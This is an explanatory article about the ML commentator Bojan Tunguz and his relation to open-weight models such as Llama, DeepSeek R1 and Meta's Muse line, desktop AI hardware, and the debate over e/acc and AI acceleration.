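# Bojan Tunguz on open-weight AI and faster AI progress

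## Who Bojan Tunguz is and what "open" means in AI

Bojan Tunguz is a physicist turned machine learning specialist who comments on artificial intelligence on X and in his Substack newsletter, Bojan's Newsletter. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Tunguz became known in the field through competitions and later worked at NVIDIA, the American chip company. His commentary bears on disputes over whether AI developers should release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and whether AI progress should go faster. He is easy to confuse with Tomasz Tunguz, a general partner at the venture capital firm Theory Ventures, who also writes about AI.

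### From physics to Kaggle

Tunguz comes from Sarajevo. According to NVIDIA's *Bojan Tunguz*, an undated staff biography, he fled to Croatia with his family during the war and then went to the United States as a high-school exchange student. He studied physics and applied physics at Stanford and earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Illinois. He also taught physics at several American universities. He worked on theory rather than data, and later joked that the only numbers he had to deal with were "indices of indices".

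In *From Academia to Kaggle and H2O.ai* (Pandey, 2019), Tunguz says he left academia because posts in theoretical physics were hard to find, especially for an immigrant, and he decided that settling down and starting a family mattered more. He tried technical writing and small-scale desktop manufacturing before he found data science. He took online courses and bootcamps and did small consulting projects, but it was Kaggle that got him hired in the field.

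Kaggle is a website that runs machine learning competitions. In a typical one, a sponsor publishes data but holds back some of the outcomes. Entrants build models to predict the missing outcomes, and the site ranks teams by score on a public leaderboard. In 2018 Tunguz's team won the Home Credit competition, in which entrants predicted which loan applicants would fail to repay. More than 7,000 teams took part, the most in Kaggle's history at that time. He has since won another competition on his own.

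Success on the site led to jobs at two startups, ZestFinance and Figure, and in 2018 at H2O.ai, a company that sells machine learning software. There he helped develop Driverless AI, a product that automates much of the work of building a predictive model, and worked with clients and the marketing and sales teams. By June 2021 he was at NVIDIA. *Grandmaster Bojan Tunguz on what it takes to break Kaggle's Top 10* (De Luce, 2021), an interview with him, describes him as the first person to rank in the top ten in all four of Kaggle's categories at once.

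Competitions reward accurate predictions. The other three categories (datasets, notebooks of shared code, and discussions) reward contributions that other users like, and Tunguz told The Business of Business that they are "not as 'objective'" for that reason. He holds the site's highest rank, Grandmaster, in all four. His record therefore shows that he builds strong models and knows what a technical audience wants to read. The second skill has some bearing on his following as a commentator.

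### What he is an expert in

He specializes in prediction from tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. In a lender's table, each row might be an applicant and each column a fact such as income or past defaults. A model learns from past applicants, where the lender already knows who repaid, and then estimates whether new applicants will repay.

Tunguz has said that he starts with a simple model, usually in XGBoost or LightGBM. These two free programs build many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. He tests the model on data he has kept aside and checks whether an improvement there also moves him up the leaderboard. If the two results don't match, he can't trust the gains his own test shows. Later he combines several models, because their errors partly cancel out.

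In 2021 he thought this area had stagnated. He also said, in Onalytica's profile *Bojan Tunguz*, written for the influencer-marketing company, that researchers had "remarkably little understanding" of why the standard methods work as well as they do. Others have since made progress on the problem he identified. Fortune (2025) reported on Prior Labs, a German startup whose founders helped pioneer a model trained in advance to make accurate predictions about a new table from just a few examples.

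Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a secondary interest for him. His team once finished third in a Kaggle contest to classify toxic comments, and he thought at the time that he was getting a good grip on the subject. By 2021 the pace of research had "downright floored" him. In an interview that year, he predicted "epochal developments" within a few years, if not much sooner, and OpenAI released ChatGPT seventeen months later. He also predicted that data scientists would soon have to specialise in text, images or tables, but this has held up less well, since a single general-purpose model now handles a good deal of all three. He told Onalytica that the language field had become very hard to keep up with.

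None of this is AI safety research. People in that field study how someone might misuse a capable model, whether training can give a model aims its makers did not intend, and what evidence would justify releasing it. Neither the biographies nor the interviews credit Tunguz with such work. He can speak with authority on how to test a model's accuracy and what it takes to run one. But his career gives him no special standing on how much a downloadable model would help someone trying to build a weapon, so readers have to judge his opinion on that by his argument.

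### The NVIDIA connection

Tunguz's current job is uncertain. NVIDIA's biography still describes him in the present tense, as a "competitive machine learning modeler", but AI Speakers Agency's *Bojan Tunguz*, an undated profile for event organisers, calls him a former senior systems software engineer at the company. The profile gives neither the date he left nor a present employer, though it lists him, without dates, as a visiting scholar at a Stanford physics laboratory.

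The connection matters because NVIDIA sells the chips that run both open and closed models. The company stands to gain when people train or run more AI, so it has an obvious interest in faster progress. Its interest in openness is more mixed. Developers of closed models are among its largest customers, but it also sells the DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, to people who want to run models they have downloaded. LMSYS (2025), a group that builds software for running language models, ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on it.

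Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have both written in support of open-weight models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* treats this as a sign that neither man expects such models to take over the world, while granting that both may have short-term incentives. That reading seems generous, because support from executives whose companies profit from the spread of AI is weak evidence that it is safe.

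The link proves less about Tunguz. Nothing in the interviews or biographies suggests that he speaks for NVIDIA on open models, and an employee can share his employer's view for his own reasons. Still, he has an interest in the hardware business. In 2021, while working at NVIDIA, he advised anyone serious about Kaggle to invest in "your own high-end hardware". The advice suited his employer, but he also gave a practical reason for it: most competitions by then needed far more computing power than the free online services supplied.

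### What he has left on the record

Much of Tunguz's commentary consists of short posts on X, many of them hard to retrieve. When Bhutani (2018), in *Interview with Kaggle GrandMaster*, brought up his habit of tweeting a top leaderboard position as soon as a contest opened, Tunguz answered that "my tweets are usually just a joke". He was talking about Kaggle, not AI policy, but the remark is a good reason to be careful about treating a one-line post as a considered position.

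The newsletter is more deliberate. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 57 issues of *Bojan's Newsletter*, all free, with the description "Bojan's musings on random topics". The twelve essays Tunguz published between 23 January and 18 November 2025 fit that description, with subjects that include home insurance in Florida, Apple's new iPhones and grade inflation at Harvard. Four of the twelve deal with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 or with doing AI work on one's own hardware. The available evidence for these essays is their titles, subtitles and dates, which show what caught his attention and sometimes his mood, but not how he argued.

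The long interviews explain his reasoning, but the dated ones run from 2018 to 2021, before Meta released the first Llama model in 2023 and the argument over open weights took its present shape. In them he is generally optimistic about AI progress, with a qualification. Asked in 2018 whether machine learning was overhyped, he said "yes and no" and compared it to the internet of the 1990s, when most attempts to exploit the new technology were ill-conceived and a bubble burst, yet use of it kept growing until it was everywhere. He was forecasting adoption in that answer and gave no view on whether anyone should speed AI up or slow it down.

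In the interview with Pandey, Tunguz called data science "the most open professional field today", meaning that an outsider could get in. As evidence he pointed to free courses, forums, Kaggle, approachable practitioners and open-source software, much of which he had used himself. The remark is weak evidence of his position on AI releases, because a field can be open to newcomers even if access to its most powerful models is restricted.

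### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model is essentially a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up roughly 70 gigabytes, so the version LMSYS tested fits in the DGX Spark's memory. At two bytes each, they would take up 140 gigabytes and would not fit.

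The developer of a closed model keeps this file private. Everyone else sends requests to the developer's service, or to a partner's, and gets answers. The developer can therefore monitor use, refuse requests, change the price or withdraw the model.

With open weights, anyone can download the model and run or modify it, subject to its licence. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall copies that people already have. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, written when Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) listed the attractions as cost, privacy and freedom of action. He expected the main practical effect to come from people who wanted to build their own models. They could fine-tune Llama, which means training it further on their own examples, or distil it, which means training another model on its outputs.

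The weights do not show how the developer made them. Someone who has the file can change the model's behaviour but cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what text it was trained on. In its strict sense, "open-source AI" requires more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code that produced them, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Many people ignore the distinction and call any model they can download "open source".

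Meta did so most prominently. When it released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", in which he compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system. But Llama came under Meta's own licence, which ruled out certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta also didn't release the training data.

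Meta's usage is partly defensible, because the limit on users affects only a handful of the world's largest companies and the model was free for everybody else, including for commercial work. But open-source licences do not exclude competitors or uses the author dislikes, and this is a large part of what the term means. On the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant in the thread *Case-in-Point* compared Meta's campaign to Microsoft's Shared Source programme of around 2004, parts of which let outsiders read the company's code but not modify it. The comparison is unfair to Meta in one respect, since people can and do modify Llama. The participant also argued, more convincingly, that Microsoft at least chose a different name, whereas Meta took over the existing one.

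An older comparison, from Rickard's *Llama/Unix*, fits better. Rickard likened Llama in 2023 to Unix, the operating system that AT&T's Bell Labs first licensed freely to institutions and later sold as proprietary software. Llama also began with access for academics, and Meta then loosened the terms but kept control of them. Rickard asked what would become "the Linux of Llama", a model with a fully permissive licence and a development process open to outsiders. On that view, a Linux would have to replace Llama, which is close to the reverse of Zuckerberg's analogy.

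Mowshowitz noted that Meta's licence forbade most of what closed models also prevented, and saw no reason to think this would stop anyone, particularly abroad. A licence binds only those who respect it or whom Meta could take to court. In practice it constrained law-abiding businesses, and by April 2025 they had alternatives. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) observed that month that Google's Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen gave Llama real competition, and that its licence was "just limiting enough" to tip a user towards something else. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions.

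Meta eventually relented and, in September 2026, released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on users and no list of forbidden purposes. Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old", but still filed the release under "open weights". That label is more exact than "open source" unless a developer also opens up the training process, because Apache 2.0 governs what people may do with the files they receive and does not oblige Meta to release the data or code used to make them.

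## His response to Llama, DeepSeek R1 and desktop AI hardware

### Llama and Meta's change of course

Muse Glimmer came out on 10 August 2026, three and a half years after the first Llama. Meta had spent part of that time moving away from open weights. It gave academics access to Llama in February 2023 and released Llama 2 on 18 July that year for commercial use as well. Two earlier open releases had gone badly for the company, with scientists and US senators among the critics. According to Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg consulted people on every side and then broke the deadlock himself. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quotes his Facebook post, which said a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress". Meta also argued that outside testing would make the models safer.

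Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters. In *Meta’s radical plan for AI*, Newton described Meta's technology as roughly on par with OpenAI's and Google's. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which overtook Llama 3.3 as the leading open model, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*.

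Llama 4 made things worse when it came out in April 2025. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the benchmarks used to score it, which would mean the scores partly measured memorization. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build the fully open OLMo models, includes a timeline of key open-weight releases up to August 2026. The timeline lists four earlier Llama models but nothing from Meta after July 2024.

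Meta then rebuilt its AI division. *Life After Llama* recounts that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new team released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 as a closed model, though Zuckerberg promised that open ones would follow. The closed release worried many developers who had built projects on Llama and had no right to the next model.

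Muse Glimmer was the first model Meta released under that promise. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, noted that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights only five days earlier and now promised to open that model too. Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Lambert pointed out that its licence, unlike Glimmer's, requires businesses that sell access to it to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

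The conditions get stricter as the models improve. Patience saw the August release as a way to reach people through hardware that Meta does not control. This commercial explanation fits the pattern fairly well, although a company might also hold back its strongest model for safety.

Tunguz's view of all this is hard to establish. His dated interviews came before Llama, and none of the twelve newsletter titles from 2025 mentions it. He published no issue between 1 March and 10 May that year, the period in which Llama 4 came out. This is weak evidence because he publishes the newsletter only occasionally, and he may well have praised Llama on X. But without a dated statement from him, his view can't be tested against Meta's later turn, and Zuckerberg's reasons for openness can't be assumed to be his.

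### DeepSeek R1

Tunguz quickly took a position on DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025, and three days later he published "The first few impressions of DeepSeek R1", subtitled "It really does feel like this is the real thing". He followed it on 27 January with "A few more very general thoughts about DeepSeek, R1, and all of that".

R1 is a reasoning model: it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach a few months earlier with o1, but kept that model closed. Anyone could download R1 under the MIT licence. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, a technical note on the model. R1 uses a design called a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a large set of small networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).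 R1 therefore needs much less calculation than its size would imply.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with a method called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores the attempts, for instance by checking the final answer to a mathematics question. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate the expected score, but this method uses the group's average instead. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison quoted, observed that models trained on such puzzles learn by themselves to break a problem into smaller calculations and to go back when they are stuck.

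Tunguz was right to call R1 "the real thing", and other close observers had a similar first impression. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, called it the first serious challenge to o1. He put its answers "a notch below" o1's but thought the much lower price could make up for this, because a user can afford to run a cheap reasoning model for longer. DeepSeek's success also lasted. It released V3.2 under the same licence that December, and in August 2026 it became the first developer of open models to receive the most requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' queries to many different models.

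The second post came out on the day Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion. Renbarger (2025), in *Market Drama Sparked by DeepSeek Rattles Nerves*, attributed the fall to news that DeepSeek had apparently built a competitive model without giant data centres full of the latest chips. Tunguz wrote in his subtitle that the excitement was palpable "and for many of the right reasons", so he may have thought some of the reasons were wrong. It would be a guess to say which, but one popular reason, the belief that R1 had cost $5.6 million, was wrong or at least badly overstated.

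*DeepSeek hype*, a blog post on the model, explains how DeepSeek reached the figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure covers computing for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. It excludes the additional training that turned V3 into R1, earlier experiments and failed attempts, salaries, and whatever DeepSeek paid for chips it owned. It also depends on the assumed rent. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

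*Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* (2025) compared DeepSeek's figure with estimates of $41 million to $78 million for GPT-4 and concluded that, if the figure was true, building state-of-the-art models was "no longer just a billionaires game". If the estimates counted the same kind of cost, DeepSeek's run was about seven to fourteen times cheaper, but the comparison doesn't show what it would cost a newcomer to discover how to do it. More efficient training also did not obviously mean that the world would need fewer chips, since a richer laboratory could apply DeepSeek's methods to a larger run and get a better model.

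For someone who only wanted to use R1, the obstacle was finding a machine that could hold the model. The training cost hardly mattered, because DeepSeek had already paid it.

### What fits on a desk

Two days after his second R1 post, Tunguz published "The Underestimated Importance of Local Development and vRAM in ML/DL Work". Local development means working on one's own computer rather than a rented one, and vRAM is the memory attached to a graphics chip (GPU). He subtitled the essay "Two more bitter lessons", presumably after "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods backed by more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise.

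The emphasis on memory is sound, because a model runs well only if its weights fit in memory that the chip can reach quickly. *For Local LLMs, Buy VRAM, Not Speed* compares its writer's newer, faster graphics card, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, with a friend's two older cards, which have 48 gigabytes between them. The friend can therefore run much larger models.

The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers have commonly used 16 bits. At that precision a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes (70 × 16 ÷ 8), while at 4 bits it needs 35. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and, as Willison noted, takes up 690 gigabytes, close to the 685 that the formula gives at 8 bits each.

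Reducing the bits is called quantization, and it works by rounding. Suppose the weights in one small block run from −0.8 to 0.7. Four bits allow sixteen values, so the software can store each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 and keep a single scale factor, 0.1, for the whole block. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2, and the computer later reads it back as 0.2. Billions of small errors like this usually reduce quality somewhat, and the loss tends to grow steeply below 4 bits. The scale factors also take up space. With one 16-bit factor for every 32 weights, a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight, and the 35 gigabytes become 39.

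Meta similarly shrank Muse Glimmer from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, small enough for a home computer with one good graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

The table applies the simple formula to several open models and compares the 4-bit size with the DGX Spark's 128 gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Sparks needed at 4 bits |
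|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of R1 | 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | One |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | One |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | One |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | Two |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | More than two |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB | More than two |

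These are minimum figures, because a running model also needs memory for the conversation so far. In its launch post, NVIDIA said Dell's version of the machine could run models of up to 200 billion parameters, and two linked together could run models of up to 400 billion. At 4 bits each, 200 billion parameters occupy 100 gigabytes, which leaves 28 gigabytes for everything else.

R1 is too large even for the linked pair. Fitting it into their combined 256 gigabytes would require storing it at about 3 bits per weight, which would leave no memory for a conversation. A workstation with four large GPUs could hold it. SuperDataScience's *Blackwell GPUs Are Now Available at Your Desk* describes one with nearly 400 gigabytes of GPU memory, but also gives its limit as 200 billion parameters. That is the same limit as the Spark's, with three times the memory, which is possible only if the two claims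 assume different precision. A buyer should therefore ask how many bits per weight a seller's limit assumes.

Most people who ran "R1" at home were using a distilled version, a smaller model that Meta or Alibaba had already released and DeepSeek had trained further on R1's output. These smaller models were useful, but the model that had rivalled o1 was the full R1. *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* reported running the 14-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip, but warned that ordinary laptops couldn't handle versions with 32 billion parameters or more.

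Memory bandwidth also limits speed. To write each token, the chip has to read every active weight from memory, so the rate cannot exceed the bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. The Spark reads 273 gigabytes a second, according to figures from the software company EXO that Willison reproduced. That allows at most eight tokens, or a few words, a second for Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits. An Apple computer with an M3 Ultra chip reads 819 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 23 tokens. The Spark does better at reading a long prompt, where it can process many tokens together and computing power matters more. EXO therefore used a Spark to read the prompt and a Mac to write the reply.

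R1 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. At 4 bits, its active weights take up only 18.5 gigabytes, so a machine with the Spark's bandwidth and enough memory could run it at up to 15 tokens a second, nearly twice the rate for the much smaller Llama. Similarly, Meta can offer a model of 816 billion parameters for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio because only 42 billion of them are active at once.

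Tunguz welcomed the Spark in a post called "Honey, I've Shrunk the Supercomputer!" on 14 October 2025, the day before it went on general sale. NVIDIA quoted two lines of his in its launch post, "Every local DS [data science]/ML/AI dev's dream" and "Hardware + software = magic". The company listed him among the early reviewers and did not mention that he had worked there. Because sellers choose favorable quotes, these show little beyond his enthusiasm.

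What that second line says about hardware has held up better than what it says about software. Willison, who also had a machine from NVIDIA to try, headed his review "great hardware, early days for the ecosystem". The Register's *DGX Spark, Nvidia’s tiniest supercomputer, tackles large models at solid speeds* gave the price as $3,000 to $4,000 and judged that the machine was built to do everything well enough but nothing especially fast.

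For that money an individual can run a quantized 70-billion-parameter model privately, with no fee per question, and can fine-tune smaller ones. Full training needs more memory, about 16 bytes per parameter by a common rule of thumb, because the computer has to keep track of how each weight is changing. One Spark therefore has room to train a model of roughly 8 billion parameters. Training a model on the scale of V3 would take a single chip more than 300 years, even if it had enough memory.

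On 10 May, Tunguz predicted in the subtitle of "Personalization of AI" that "We are all gonna get our own AI", one that caters to each person's desires and needs. Nine days later he proposed a personalized assistant for dealing with Florida's home insurers. Given his interest in local hardware, the prediction could refer to models that people own, but it also fits closed models that a company personalizes by storing what each user tells it. Meta's new AI division promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and then made its first model proprietary. If most people end up with an assistant that a company hosts and can withdraw, Tunguz's prediction will have come true with little contribution from open weights.

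### Open models in late 2026

The best open models are now close behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on 1 September, the top four models in an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader, at 60 percent of its price. Mozilla estimated that open models trail by 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks each kind of model can complete. The research group Epoch AI estimated about four months. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, found a lag of two to five months at a tenth of the cost. Mozilla campaigns for open software and Hugging Face depends on it, but Epoch has no such stake and its estimate is similar.

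The gap between models varies widely by task. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means its work would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. The gap was wider still on finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Developers ran most of the head-to-head tests on K3 themselves.

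Models that a person can run at home lag much further behind. Mozilla found that the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below the top of the index, while the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below. So open models have nearly caught up mainly for people who can rent or buy a server. In a survey for the same study, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but open models reached production less often, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing.

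The strongest open models are Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they probably favour cheap models more than the market as a whole does. DeepSeek raised its prices that month, by as much as 4.6 times for output. Users of a closed model would have had to pay more or switch models, but other companies can host DeepSeek's weights and compete on price.

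Western developers still release open models, but few at this level. The timeline in Lambert's lecture has only one Western entry after 2024, OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025. Muse Spark Open came out two months after the timeline ends, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Western licence terms are not always looser than Chinese ones. Kimi K3 has a $20 million condition much like the one on Muse Spark Open, while DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 are under Apache 2.0.

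## Faster progress and effective accelerationism

On 1 March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Tunguz published a newsletter post called "A Couple of Whirlwind Weeks in AI", subtitled "We be accelerating a wee bit more". In the preceding two weeks, xAI had released Grok 3, Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI GPT-4.5. By then, "accelerate" was also the slogan of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members want AI to advance faster and oppose regulation that would slow it down.

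### The founders' argument

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several people replied to ask what it was. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist who had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then founded Extropic, a computing startup. In *Ep 76*, a podcast interview with Verdon, Lonsdale describes e/acc as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements".

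Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out the philosophy in July 2022 in "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets". They started from thermodynamics, particularly the Crooks fluctuation theorem. If a microscopic process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same process running backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. When Q is ten times kT, it is about 22,000 times as likely. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo. The physicist Jeremy England used relations of this kind to suggest that matter with a steady supply of outside energy may drift into arrangements that absorb and release energy well, and that this could help explain life.

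Verdon and bayeslord extended the idea to intelligence, markets and civilization, each of which they saw as a better way to capture and use energy. They argued that the universe favours this kind of growth and that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping it along. Verdon has since proposed measuring progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use.

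England's hypothesis is serious, though unproven. Its extension to civilizations is much weaker, because the theorem compares a process with its own reverse and doesn't imply that a civilization that uses more energy is likelier than one that uses less. Even if it did, likely outcomes are not always good ones. A forest fire, for example, also releases a great deal of heat. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, so a future in which machines replaced people could count as a success. Many people would reject that view, and someone who wants faster AI because it might cure cancer has no reason to accept it.

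Their opposition to central control is easier to defend. They saw markets as a form of intelligence that moves resources to where they produce growth, and they thought a central authority would do this badly and reduce the variety that adaptation needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued in 1945 that no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He made this argument without relying on thermodynamics, and opponents of AI regulation can do the same today.

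The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought e/acc a much larger audience. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", naming Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it existed, were "a form of murder". A month later, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen was furious at the "doomer" movement.

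Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism, the charitable movement whose name e/acc parodies, as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. Verdon and Andreessen both stand to profit from faster AI. That is a reason to check the claim that delaying AI causes deaths, but the claim could still be true.

### Techno-optimism and d/acc

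Andreessen's title blurs e/acc with ordinary techno-optimism, which is much more common. An ordinary techno-optimist thinks technology has mostly made life better and will probably continue to do so, but can also want regulators to test new drugs, aircraft and AI models.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is an optimist of this sort. He replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay, "My techno-optimism", in which he agreed with much of the manifesto but treated AI as an exception, because it might become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours. He proposed "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Because some technologies mainly help attackers and others defenders, speeding up everything equally might leave the world no safer, so Buterin would speed up the defensive ones first. His examples included vaccines and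 air filtration against pandemics, and software that is harder to break into.

In January 2025 he discussed a much stronger measure that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, if legal liability rules proved insufficient. No consistent follower of e/acc could support that, so d/acc is not just a milder version of e/acc. A practical difficulty with d/acc is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. For example, an AI model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

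### Where Tunguz stands

Tunguz clearly enjoys fast progress. In 2021 he was already "floored" by the pace of language research and predicted "epochal developments", and his first posts on R1 were just as enthusiastic. The March 2025 subtitle also describes AI as speeding up, with evident pleasure, but does not call for anyone to speed it up further. It could be a nod to e/acc. If so, it shows that he knew the slogan and expected his readers to know it, but not that he endorsed the philosophy.

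He also discussed the subject on the podcast Infinite Loops in 2023. The show notes list the speed of AI progress, an "AI Feedback Flywheel", how quickly AI would transform different sectors, and the problems that language models can't solve. They don't include his answers, so it is unclear from them whether he saw self-reinforcing AI progress as wonderful, alarming or both.

There is no comparable evidence that he opposes regulation. His newsletter comes closest in the subtitle of his post on Florida's home insurers, where he promised that an AI assistant could save readers from "Bureaucratic Nightmares and Manipulative Sales Tactics". He was complaining there about buying insurance. He likes models that run at home, which might give him a reason to dislike restrictions on downloads, but that view can't be attributed to him unless he states it.

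The record has equally little about catastrophe. None of his twelve newsletter titles from 2025 mentions AI risk, the people who worry about it, or e/acc by name. One, from June, refers to a "solution to the Fermi's Paradox" from OpenAI's o3-pro. The paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. Some proposed answers involve civilizations destroying themselves, but the title doesn't indicate whether o3-pro's does.

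His biographies and interviews don't present him as a member of e/acc either, though he may have said more on X, where he posts far more often. Judging by the sources that can be dated, he is an enthusiast for AI progress and probably a techno-optimist in the ordinary sense, but what he has written under his own name in the newsletter doesn't support calling him an accelerationist. The case for speed has been made by Verdon, Andreessen and others.

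### What a year of delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent some of those deaths, for example by finding treatments, each year of delay means more people die. This is the best argument for faster progress, and it doesn't depend on effective accelerationism's claims about thermodynamics.

The main objection is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. As a rough comparison, suppose that AI would prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. The delay would then save lives overall, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points (6 million divided by 8.3 billion). If AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises to about 0.7 points. A ten-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by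 ten times as much.

These figures count only people alive today. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counted the enormous number who might live in the future. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Many people don't give that much weight to those who may never be born, but a short delay that greatly reduces the risk looks worthwhile even if only people alive today are counted.

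Saving lives is a stronger reason for faster AI progress than increasing wealth. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones pointed out that extra income matters less to people as they get richer, so they should be reluctant to risk their lives for it. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. In his model, people would accept a much larger risk if AI greatly reduced mortality than if it only made them rich.

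All of this assumes that a delay would reduce the risk, and Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that some delays would increase it. Safety measures cost time and money, and a company can afford them more easily when it is well ahead. If the leading companies stopped on their own, the ones behind would catch up and take greater risks. Decker also sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone within the next three years. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent.)

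That is a good argument against stopping alone. It doesn't apply in the same way to an agreement that binds everyone, though such an agreement would have to hold in China as well as California. If the danger is more than three years off, it may make sense to delay a pause until the models are closer to being dangerous, when researchers could study the systems that worry them.

### The accelerationist reply

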